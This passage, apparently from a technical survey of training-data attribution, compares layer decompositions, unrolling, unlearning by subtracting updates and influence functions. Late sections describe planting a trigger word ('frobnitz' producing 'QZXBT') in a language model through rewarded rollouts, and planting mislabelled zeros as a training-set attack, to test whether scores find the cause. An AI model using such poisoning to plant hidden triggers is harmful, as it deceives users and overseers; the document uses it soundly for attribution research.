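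That is much faster than in the earlier experiment, probably because they used four times the weight decay and a larger share of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues had found that weaker weight decay lengthens the delay and that enough data removes it.

The output layer had the most influence on predictions during memorisation. The influence of the attention and linear layers peaked next, and then the output layer's influence peaked again. The embedding began to influence predictions only after memorisation, and its influence was still rising slightly at the end, while the influence of all the other layers fell.

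Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent sums, and that the embedding and output layer then aligned with it. On this account, the model removes memorised answers in the last phase, and its outer layers also learn to use the middle layers' representation.

ExPLAIND also found that weight decay had more influence than the training data at the end of training, mainly through the embedding and output layer. This partly reflects the training settings and how decay is counted. Weight decay removed 0.4 percent of every weight at each step, so an update from step 800 kept only about 1 percent of its size by step 1,939. The network had to keep relearning anything it was to retain. ExPLAIND counts decay separately instead of shrinking the earlier updates, so large terms for relearning and for decay offset each other.

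*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) supports the main point about the output layer, although it recorded no updates. The study measured the last layer separately from the representation that feeds it. It projected the representation onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier could still separate the answers at least half the time. A smaller number means the representation separates the answers more robustly.

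Across modular addition and two other tasks, roughly 5 to 50 percent of the total improvement on test data came before test accuracy started to rise. The last layer's gradients favoured the training examples, most strongly between the end of memorisation and the start of generalisation. Both studies suggest that the last layer fits the training pairs before the layers below have a representation that generalises.

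However, Chou and colleagues found that the representation improved from early in training, whereas Eichin and colleagues found that the middle layers' influence peaked later. Both can be right because Eichin and colleagues split the outputs. A change in a middle layer therefore counts only to the extent that the output layer passes it on, and an improvement that the output layer doesn't yet use gets a low score. Splitting the middle layer's activations instead would reveal that improvement.

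### Cycles in the influence scores

The decomposition also gives the influence of each training pair on each prediction. Eichin and colleagues added up these influences over 50 steps at a time and arranged them in a grid ordered by the sum a + b. Part of each pair's influence was much the same on all predictions. After memorisation, diagonal stripes also appeared in the grid, because each pair most strongly affected predictions whose sums differed from its own by regular intervals. The interval was about 2 at first and grew as training continued.

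To study the pattern late in training, they compared the influences behind every two predictions using cosine similarity, then fitted the similarities with waves of different lengths. A wave of length 113 had a coefficient of 0.112, and the next largest was 0.008. Predictions for the sums 3 and 116, which have the same answer, therefore drew on the training data in similar ways, while those for 3 and 60 had little in common. (The paper calls 113 a frequency, but its account of the early stripes fits only if the number is the length of a cycle.)

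This seems to conflict with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, whose waves repeat every 2.2 to 8.1 numbers. Eichin and colleagues regard the long cycle as the overall result of such faster waves. Their fit tests this only weakly, because it included only whole-number lengths from 2 to 113. That excluded a wave that repeats every 3.2 numbers, and because 113 is prime, 113 was the only length tested that fits evenly around the circle. The result shows that influence follows the circular order of the answers, but not that the network adds using a single slow wave.

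### The transplant test

The best evidence about the middle layers comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the influence scores. Eichin and colleagues copied the trained attention layer and first linear layer into a new network, gave the other layers random starting weights, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without first memorising the training pairs.

Copying only the attention layer had the same effect in a five-run experiment. Copying layers from step 1,539 of the original training also led to rapid generalisation, but final accuracy was slightly lower, which suggests that the middle layers were still improving at that point.

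The test shows that a new embedding and output layer can learn the general solution quickly when the attention layer is already trained, but not that a network has to learn the attention layer first. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, got a similar speed-up by copying only the embedding. They trained a small network with no attention layers until it got 30 percent of the test pairs right, then used its embedding to initialise an eight-layer transformer, which generalised with little delay. In a two-layer transformer initialised this way, test accuracy reached 95 percent only 46 epochs after training accuracy did.

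It is also unclear whether the transplant worked because of the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, or because of the value and output matrices. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the attention weight on each of the three input tokens at one third. An otherwise standard transformer still learned addition modulo 113 in all ten runs, and training and test accuracy rose together. The task therefore doesn't require learned attention patterns, so the value and output matrices may explain the transplant's success. Copying them without the query and key matrices would test this.

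The size of the copied weights could matter too, since some researchers attribute grokking to large starting weights. Copying a shuffled version of the trained layer would test this, because the shuffled weights would be the same size but have no learned structure.

Eichin and colleagues also copied layers from the finished network into earlier checkpoints. Copying the final embedding, second linear layer and output layer together raised accuracy by over 15 percent, while copying other combinations lowered it. These results could mean that the outer layers had aligned with the middle ones, or only that weight decay had removed memorised answers from the outer layers.

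The errors give some support to alignment. Before the swap, many wrong answers were off by regular intervals, as one would expect if the network already used a circular representation but read it imprecisely. Swapping in the final outer layers reduced these errors. There is no obvious reason why leftover memorised answers would produce such a regular pattern.

Late generalisation can also arise in other ways. Chou and colleagues re-examined a network that seemed to grok MNIST after starting with unusually large weights and training on only 1,000 images. Its representations got worse before its test accuracy rose, and its final accuracy was about 80 percent, while a much simpler classifier can reach nearly 98 percent. With normal starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared.

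### Two phases in EuroLLM's pretraining

EuroLLM-1.7B is a multilingual language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues had 37 saved checkpoints from the first part of its pretraining, but not the weights from the steps in between. At each checkpoint, they built a new batch of 3,072 sequences with the same mix of languages as the original batches and used it to simulate one update. They then took the resulting change in loss on a separate batch and divided it among the model's weights.

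The results therefore show which layers would have reduced the loss if the model had trained on one more batch at each checkpoint. They do not show how the real updates produced the model or any of its activations. The average simulated update lowered the loss by 0.0006, so all 37 together lowered it by about 0.02, while a language model's loss typically falls by several units over a whole pretraining run.

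The parts added up to the simulated changes with an average error of less than 0.01% of the average change. This confirms the calculation, but not how it divided the changes among layers.

Until about step 60,000, most of the reduction in loss came from the feed-forward (MLP) layers, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the lower and middle layers became relatively more influential, and attention layers contributed more. At about the same point, weight decay on the output matrix went from lowering the loss to raising it.

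Eichin and colleagues hypothesize that the model first built representations, mainly in its feed-forward layers, and later learned to combine information from different parts of the text, with attention contributing more. They observed the change at step 60,000 in one training run of one model, and they did not run an equivalent of the transplant test.

The layer results also leave out momentum. The checkpoints include the running average of past gradients, but the researchers couldn't divide that average among the batches that produced it, so they analysed it separately. Its effect on the loss kept changing sign from one checkpoint to the next. Because past gradients usually supply most of a step, the two-phase pattern may describe only a small part of each update.

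### Following features across checkpoints

Another way to study pretraining is to compare the activations at different checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) does this with *crosscoders*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once. A crosscoder learns one list of features for all the checkpoints, but gives each feature a separate direction in each checkpoint's activations. Researchers can therefore recognise the same feature even if the model later represents it differently.

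They studied three models with about a billion parameters each, using activations from the middle layer. They tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural noun. For every feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the absolute value of each estimate by the feature's total across all the compared checkpoints. A score of 1 means that the feature affected agreement at only that checkpoint.

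The table gives scores for some of the features in Pythia, an English-language model, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
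| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular words or fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features that had worked in only one language were replaced by features shared between languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared the most features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

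This order resembles the one in EuroLLM. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens, so one might expect feed-forward layers to learn about individual words before attention contributes much to grammar. But the timing differs too much for the two studies to be describing the same event. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At the batch size of the simulated updates, EuroLLM's change at step 60,000 came after about 750 billion tokens, well beyond the last Pythia checkpoint in the table.

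The results show more consistently that a model can keep changing internally while its accuracy stays the same. Pythia's accuracy on agreement levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but new features for agreement kept appearing. The addition network's middle and outer layers likewise kept changing for more than 1,000 steps after it had learned nearly all its training pairs.

Crosscoders can't identify the updates or training texts that produced a feature. The preposition feature became important somewhere between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but the scores don't show when in that range it happened or how much the feed-forward and attention layers each contributed. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that the labels depend on human judgement, that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that their estimates don't strictly guarantee causation. By contrast, the EuroLLM analysis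 can attribute a fall in loss to a group of weights but can't identify what those weights learned.

In principle, one could combine the two methods. A crosscoder gives a direction for the preposition feature in the finished model's activations. The dot product of an activation with that direction is a differentiable function of the weights, so the path decomposition could split its growth by training step, layer and example. An exact split would require the weights and optimiser state from every step, which public checkpoints don't provide.

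## Subtracting an update compared with retraining without it

An update's share of an activation usually differs from how much the activation would change if the layer were retrained without that update. In the toy layer, skipping an early step would have changed the later updates. The size of the difference depends on how much those later updates would have made up for the missing one.

### One weight, two steps

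Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0 and has a target of 2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w − 2)², so the gradient is w − 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves the weight halfway to the target. The first update adds 1 and the second adds 0.5, so training ends with w at 1.5.

Subtracting the first update of 1 from the final weight of 1.5 leaves 0.5. But if training had skipped the first step, the weight would still have been 0 at the second step, which would have moved it by 1 instead of 0.5, so the run would have ended at 1. The first step's counterfactual effect, the difference between the two runs, is therefore 0.5, half the amount subtracted.

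| Steps removed | Final weight after subtraction | Final weight after retraining | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Subtracting step 2 gives the same result as retraining without it, because no later step depended on it. The same holds for any unbroken run of updates that includes the last one. This is why Irie and colleagues could say that masking all the clothing examples would restore their network's skill with digits.

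The counterfactual effects of the two steps add up to 1, but removing both changes the weight by 1.5. When only one step is removed, the other makes up for part of its effect. The final weight therefore can't be split into parts that match these single-step effects.

Path decompositions have the same limitation. They also give 1 and 0.5 here, because they account for changes in every layer during training but still treat the actual sequence of updates as fixed.

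### How later steps absorb an earlier one

We can estimate the true effect of an update by tracking the difference d between the weights of two training runs, one of which skips the update. Immediately after the skipped step, d is the missing update. At the next step, both runs subtract the learning rate times a gradient, but they compute the gradient at slightly different weights.

The difference between those gradients is approximately Hd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of that step's loss. The new gap is therefore

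d − ηHd = (I − ηH)d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Repeating this for all the remaining steps gives

effect of update s on the final weights ≈ (I − ηHₙ) … (I − ηHₛ₊₁) Δₛ

In the one-weight example, the gradient w − 2 rises by 1 for every unit of w, so H is 1 and the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Only one step follows the first update, so the update's effect is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, as in the table. The answer is exact because the curvature of a squared error is constant. Setting every H to zero reduces the formula to plain subtraction.

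Researchers call this *unrolling* because it treats all of training as one long calculation and differentiates through it. The Hessian covers all the network's weights together, so removing an update to one layer also changes later updates to other layers.

Each later training step multiplies an update's effect by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in the update's direction. In a flat direction, the full effect remains. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, only about half a percent is left after 50 steps. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor is greater than 1 and the effect grows. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes training as forgetting its earlier movements in high-curvature directions.

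An early update can therefore contribute a lot to an activation even if retraining without it would barely change that activation. The very early updates that ranked highest at one layer of Pfahler and Morik's image network may be examples. Weight decay adds a similar effect by changing the factor to (1 − d)I − ηH, where d is now the fraction of the weights removed at each step. The version of the sum that counts decay as shrinkage includes the (1 − d)I term but omits the curvature term, −ηH.

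### Testing the correction

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, checked this formula against retraining. They trained small models on 200 examples each, then retrained each model 200 times with the same starting weights and batch order, leaving out a different example each time. The data were census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits.

They compared the estimated and true effects on the loss with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For logistic regression, which has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95. For networks with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on the census records and 0.45 on the other two datasets. The formula uses the Hessians from the actual training run, but a neural network's Hessians change when its weights do. For non-convex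 losses, the researchers' bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

Unrolling also requires the weights from every step. Hara and colleagues tried retracing only the last epoch, which was about as good as retracing every epoch at finding harmful training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, their main test removed the images only from the last of 20 epochs, so it couldn't show whether the shorter version misses effects from earlier ones.

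Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Using six checkpoints, they applied it to a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did. They also found that an accurate Hessian mattered. An earlier method, Hydra, had set the Hessian to zero to save computation, which amounts to subtracting an example's gradients without correction.

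### Deleting data by subtracting updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) uses subtraction to delete personal data from trained networks. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but a model trained on the data can still leak information about it. Retraining from scratch without the data would solve this but takes a lot of computation. The researchers instead record the update from each batch and a list of its examples. When someone asks for deletion, they subtract every update whose batch contained that person's data.

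Graves and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the updates from some batches doesn't give the same model as training without those batches, but they expect the difference to be small when few batches are involved.

They tested the method with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on MNIST and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Subtraction immediately removed the network's ability to recognise a deleted class. In the CIFAR-100 test, subtraction removed about 6 percent of the batches and lowered accuracy on the other classes, but that accuracy recovered after a little more training.

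The researchers also ran a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular image was in the training data. The attack identified 97 percent of the target images as training data before subtraction and none afterward. The paper's baseline, "naive retraining", continued training the existing network on the remaining data and took three epochs to reach the same result. Because that network had already been trained on the target images, the comparison can't show how close subtraction comes to training from scratch without them.

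Accuracy stayed close to its original level when the researchers removed up to 1 percent of the batches, but fell quickly beyond that. If 50,000 images are split into batches of 64, as few as eight images scattered at random would appear in about 1 percent of the batches. Subtracting a batch's update also removes what the network learned from the other 63 images in it.

### The gap from real retraining

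Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared subtracting updates with retraining. They trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, for 50 epochs in batches of 32. They then removed some or all of the 3s, either by subtraction or by retraining from the same starting weights. The table gives average accuracy over 20 networks.

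| 3s removed | Remaining images, subtraction | Remaining images, retraining | Removed images, subtraction | Removed images, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 11% | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A single image takes part in 50 of about 1,600 updates, or 3 percent. Subtracting those updates lowered accuracy on the remaining images by 40 points. When measured by retraining without the image, its counterfactual effect was zero. Accuracy did not fall, and the retrained networks still recognised the omitted image because the other 3s were enough to learn from.

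Two errors contribute to this damage, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Subtraction doesn't account for how later updates would have compensated, and it removes the contributions of the 31 other images in each batch. Subtracting only the image's own gradients, which Pfahler's later software records, would avoid the second error. That error is worst when all the 3s are removed, because nearly every batch contained at least one 3, so subtraction undid almost all of training. Becker and Liebig noted that the networks moved back towards their starting weights.

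In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) studied what makes the gap larger. They measured the *verification error*, which is the distance between the weights after an approximate deletion and the weights after retraining. They expanded the training steps much as above to derive an estimate of this error that doesn't require retraining. The estimate increases with the number of steps, the average curvature and the distance the weights moved in training.

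The researchers tested the estimate by deleting one early batch, which they did by adding back its gradient, and measuring the gap between the result and a network retrained without that batch. As ResNet-18 trained for longer on CIFAR-10, both the estimate and the true gap grew, with a correlation of 0.93 from the start of training and 0.97 from a later stage. Training that moved the weights less reduced the gap. Adding a penalty for this purpose while fine-tuning a language model on film reviews cut the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57, and accuracy stayed at about 92 percent.

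Removing the gap completely takes a lot of computation. By their count, when training uses one example at a time, calculating the main correction terms that involve a particular example takes as much computation as training again.

Thudi and colleagues also tested amnesiac unlearning in 27 training set-ups. They compared the verification error with a membership inference score for how likely the deleted example was to have been in the training data. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. A failed membership inference attack is therefore poor evidence that subtraction has reproduced the retrained network. Verification error also has a weakness, because reordering a network's neurons changes the weights but not the outputs, but in Becker and Liebig's experiment the outputs differed too.

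### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of removing an example from the finished model alone. It gives the rate at which the best weights would move if the example counted slightly more or less in the loss. For a model trained to its optimum on N examples, removing example z changes the weights by approximately

(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. At the optimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel. Removing one leaves the others unbalanced, and the weights move until the curvature of the loss restores the balance, so they move further in flat directions. Taking the dot product of this change with the gradient of some other quantity, such as the loss on a test example, estimates how that quantity would change.

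Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, each with its own target and a loss of half the squared error. The best weight is the average target, say 3. Removing an example whose target is 5 lowers the average by 2/99. The formula gives (1/100) × 1 × (3 − 5), a fall of 2/100, which is very close to the exact change.

Influence functions are closely related to unrolling. If training keeps returning to an example whose gradient g stays the same, each return adds an update, and later steps have shrunk the older ones more. With a constant Hessian, the total is

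η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] g

As the number of steps grows, this approaches H⁻¹g. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) uses this limit to estimate influence without inverting the Hessian. With the learning rate and curvature of the two-step example, the series is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1, which is 1/H.

The series converges only if the loss curves upwards in every direction and the learning rate η is small enough. A neural network's loss also has flat and downward-curving directions, so researchers add a positive constant, called *damping*, to the curvature. Bae and colleagues show that stopping after K steps has about the same effect as a damping of 1/(ηK). On this view, an influence function is roughly an unrolling that treats the whole of training as a single segment.

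*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the usual argument for influence functions assumes a convex loss with a single best set of weights. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, and their training often stops well before an optimum. The formula also ignores when training used an example, whereas unrolling can account even for batch order, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes. In tests by Hara and colleagues, influence functions ranked the effects of removing examples less accurately than unrolling did, with a tau of 0.27 to 0.54 for the small networks.

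### Which text speeds up an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to trace single attention heads to training text, then retrained the models to test the result. They focused on *induction heads*, which copy from earlier in the text. When a token A appears again after an earlier A followed by B, an induction head attends to that B and raises B's score as the next token. For instance, after "Mr Dursley … Mr", it raises the score of "Dursley".

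They restricted the gradients and the Hessian in the usual formula to the weights of one head, and they replaced the loss on a test example with a measure of how much the head raises the correct token's score in repeated random sequences. They then scored every training sample from the period when the head formed. For the smallest model, this was about a million samples, from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

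The experiments used four Pythia language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. In one set of runs, the researchers ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, which made up at most 10 percent of the samples they had scored. In another, they inserted extra copies of a similar number of these samples. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

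By the end of training, however, the heads had reached similar strength in all the runs. The results show only that the removed samples affected how quickly the heads developed, although Chen and colleagues describe the samples as necessary for that development. Even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples during the formation period, the smallest model's induction score rose noticeably. High-scoring samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from other periods worked about as well when swapped in. The researchers conclude that the head develops steadily as training text accumulates, and that high-scoring samples speed up its development.

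This is the one-weight example on a larger scale. The updates from the high-scoring samples are part of the sum that forms the finished head. If those samples are left out of training, updates from later text make many of the same changes to the head. Other heads may also compensate. In the 160-million-parameter model, removing or repeating samples weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head seemed to stop acting as an induction head.

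Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX and strings of apparent nonsense. Repeated text plausibly teaches a head to copy, but repetition doesn't explain the whole result, because random samples that matched the top ones in repeated phrases, subject area and some other respects had a weaker effect. The researchers also had a language model write programs to generate text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the formation period by 10 to 16 percent, even though the patterns came from the smallest model's top samples.

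The retraining supports the ranking of samples more than the formula behind it. The heads formed within the first 2,000 steps, when the models were far from any optimum, so there is little reason to trust the size of the predicted effects. Much like a layer-wise decomposition, a calculation restricted to one head also leaves out a sample's effect on the layers that feed it. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those would have taken too much compute, so they only inspected the top-ranked samples.

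### The case for additive splits

Those who favour additive splits can reply that they are describing the model that exists. Its final weight of 1.5 consists of 1 from the first step and 0.5 from the second, whereas a run that skipped the first step would have produced a different weight with a different history. Garima and colleagues took a similar view of duplicate photographs, which TracIn credits equally even though either would have been enough.

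The answer to the counterfactual question also depends on what happens instead. Skipping step 1 lowers the final weight by 0.5, but if training had used another example with the same target in that step, the weight would still have reached 1.5. Hara and colleagues left the example out of its batch, while someone with a fixed training budget would probably replace it.

Retraining is noisy too. Thudi and colleagues point out that two runs with the same starting weights and data order can end at different weights because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. Bae and colleagues call the effect of removing an example from a single run "noisy and idiosyncratic", and average over many runs instead. That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and may not hold for the particular model someone wants to explain.

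These are good reasons to keep additive splits as descriptions, although the splits also depend on conventions, such as how to count weight decay. But the reasons don't justify using a high score to predict what would happen without an update. Someone who wants to delete a person's photographs, or to stop a behaviour from forming, needs that prediction, and Becker and Liebig's results show that subtraction can get it badly wrong.

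Claims about causes therefore need a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues retrained without the top-ranked samples, and Eichin and colleagues transplanted trained layers into new networks. Researchers can also use known training examples to teach a model a behaviour, then check whether a score identifies those examples.

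## Testing dot product, cosine similarity and gradient size against a known cause

Several studies have tested attribution scores against training examples known to have caused a behaviour. The scores they tested compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of a test example, whereas the layer-wise scores compare a contribution with a pre-activation.

For one training example and one layer, both kinds of dot product grow in proportion to the training example's error, so findings about the effect of size should also apply to contributions. But a gradient score depends on the test example's loss, while a contribution score depends on the pre-activation, so one may identify the right examples where the other would not.

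### Basic checks on similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of finding the training example most relevant to a prediction, using six datasets of images, text and tables. They required the ranking of examples to change when a random network replaced the trained one, and the top example to belong to the predicted class. They also randomly merged the original classes into two. If cats and trucks both became "class A", the top example for a cat still had to be a cat.

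| Measure | Top example from the predicted class | Top example from the same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Dot product of last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |

The dot products did badly because a few training examples with very long gradients ranked first for many different test inputs. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the test gradient scores 0.8, while one with length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.0. The second example ranks higher although it is almost unrelated to the test input.

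The last row of the table casts doubt on the attention weights of Irie and colleagues, because those are also dot products between a layer's inputs. It is consistent with their observation that one picture of a 0 kept appearing among the top matches.

The gradient cosine's success is harder to transfer. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, the gradient cosine equals the cosine between the two errors times the cosine between the two inputs. The error cosine is never negative for two examples of the same class, which gives the measure a built-in advantage on the class test. But the error cosine alone did no better than chance at finding the original class in an image network. The cosine score of a single-example update also does not depend on how well the inputs match, so it may well have the same weakness at the last layer.

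These checks only show whether an explanation looks sensible. A training image of a cat can resemble the test image without having affected the prediction.

### Examples that the network learns too easily

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, planted a known cause by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "aeroplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. They then trained networks to tell the two classes apart. These networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without the zeros classified them as frogs or aeroplanes about equally often, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible.

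None of the standard methods consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. This happened because the networks learned the zeros very easily. The zeros' typical loss soon fell several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and a small loss means a small gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the *low-loss penalty*.

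Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. Applying this *renormalisation* to TracInCP gives a sum of cosines over checkpoints, which they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity). With renormalisation, the top five examples were consistently zeros, and a standard measure of how highly all 150 ranked improved by up to 25 times. Renormalisation also helped, or at least did no harm, in a retraining test on ordinary photographs with no planted examples. They still warn against concluding that gradient size doesn't matter, because large gradients have large effects on the model.

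The experiment also exposed a problem with scoring single steps. Within the third epoch, the typical loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. Because TracIn scores an example at the step that used it, it scored some zeros far higher than nearly identical ones that came later. The scores are fair for that run, since the higher-scoring zeros did move the weights more, but different zeros would have scored highest if the data had been shuffled differently, and a ranking of contributions has the same problem.

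### Which layer to compare

Most of these methods are too expensive to run on all of a large model's weights, so researchers often use only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that this is a poor choice because training examples pull the last layer's weights in opposing directions. They measure this with a *cancellation ratio*:

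cancellation ratio = (sum of the sizes of all the examples' pulls on the weights) / (distance the weights moved)

In a small classifier of news stories, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. Nearly every training example changes the biases, but the changes mostly cancel out. Leaving just 102 biases out of the calculation made the training examples' scores much better. Removing the examples ranked as most helpful to a prediction and retraining lowered the score for the correct class by an average of 0.065 when the ranking left out the biases, and by 0.036 when it included them.

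Gradients of different examples were also more similar in later layers. Their average cosine rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. In the retraining test, choosing examples by their first-layer scores lowered the prediction by 0.077, while choosing them by their last-layer scores lowered it by only 0.016. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend computing the scores from the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model.

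In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) disagree with Yeh and colleagues about which layer to use and why. They added wrong labels to eight language datasets, removed the 30 percent of examples that each method ranked lowest, and retrained, with ten seeds per set-up. The cancellation ratio barely predicted which layers would give useful scores. In the larger models, early and middle attention layers often did better than the embeddings. The last layer was usually a poor choice, as Yeh and colleagues had found. But for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, no method or layer beat removing examples at random.

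The equivalent ratio for a pre-activation is the sum of the lengths of all the contributions divided by the length of Wf. It would be worth reporting because it measures how much of training cancelled out for that input. But Vitel and Chhabra's results suggest that a high ratio isn't a good reason to ignore a layer.

When one score combines several layers, the layers with large gradients can also dominate it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that in one of their image networks, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but supplied more than half of the gradient's length. They therefore also tried renormalising each layer separately. This problem affects a path decomposition that adds up effects from every layer, but not a layer-wise decomposition.

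### A planted trigger word

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether these scores can locate individual training steps. It introduces BehaviorTrace, an open set of evaluation tools. Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz".

Training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own responses instead of showing it correct ones. In GRPO, the version used here, the model writes a group of responses, called *rollouts*, to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each of the 1,000 training steps used four groups of four rollouts.

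A short warm-up on ten written examples first gave the model a tendency to produce the word. During the first 200 reinforcement-learning steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained the word. The rollouts that received the bonus, about 1,500 out of 16,000, are the known cause.

Nautiyal checked the cause by retraining, though in an earlier set-up where the bonus continued throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts cut the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. In the first run, the word still appeared about 65 percent of the time without the rewarded rollouts, because the warm-up had already taught much of the association.

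In the main experiment, Nautiyal scored each step by comparing its gradient with the gradient for producing "QZXBT", and gave every rollout the score of its step. The precision in the table is the share of bonus rollouts among the n top-ranked rollouts, where n is the total number of bonus rollouts.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Cosine (GAS) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
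| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance, within the window of real training | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

Ranking steps by the size of their gradient (fourth row), with no information about "QZXBT", did about as well as the targeted scores and beat all of them on two of the three seeds. A result of more than four times chance is therefore less impressive than it looks.

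This is because GRPO produces no update when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, since none is above average. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. The scores therefore identified the steps where the model was really training, but not the rollouts from which it learned the word. Picking rollouts at random from that window would have beaten every method in the table. When Nautiyal ranked only the rollouts inside the window, every method came within about 0.03 of chance.

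This test could hardly have distinguished dot product from cosine similarity, because it left so little room for any score to do well. The identical first two rows therefore don't show that the two are interchangeable.

### Why one update can't single out one example

All 16 rollouts in a step share one update, so they get the same score. If eight of them received the bonus, even a perfect method that ranked the step first would be correct for only half of its rollouts. This is why the best possible precision is below 0.6.

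The same limit applies to a contribution Δₜf, so the researcher has to record each example's gradient separately. The single-class mini-batches of Pfahler and Morik avoid this limit only for whole classes. Averaging over epochs isn't possible here, because reinforcement learning of this kind usually uses each response in only one step. A better score wouldn't help either, since the update no longer contains the information needed to tell the examples apart.

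### Scoring the rollouts separately

The training logs didn't include the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal had the model from step 100 write new groups of responses and computed a gradient for each response. Nautiyal then tested whether a score ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one from the same group without it. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

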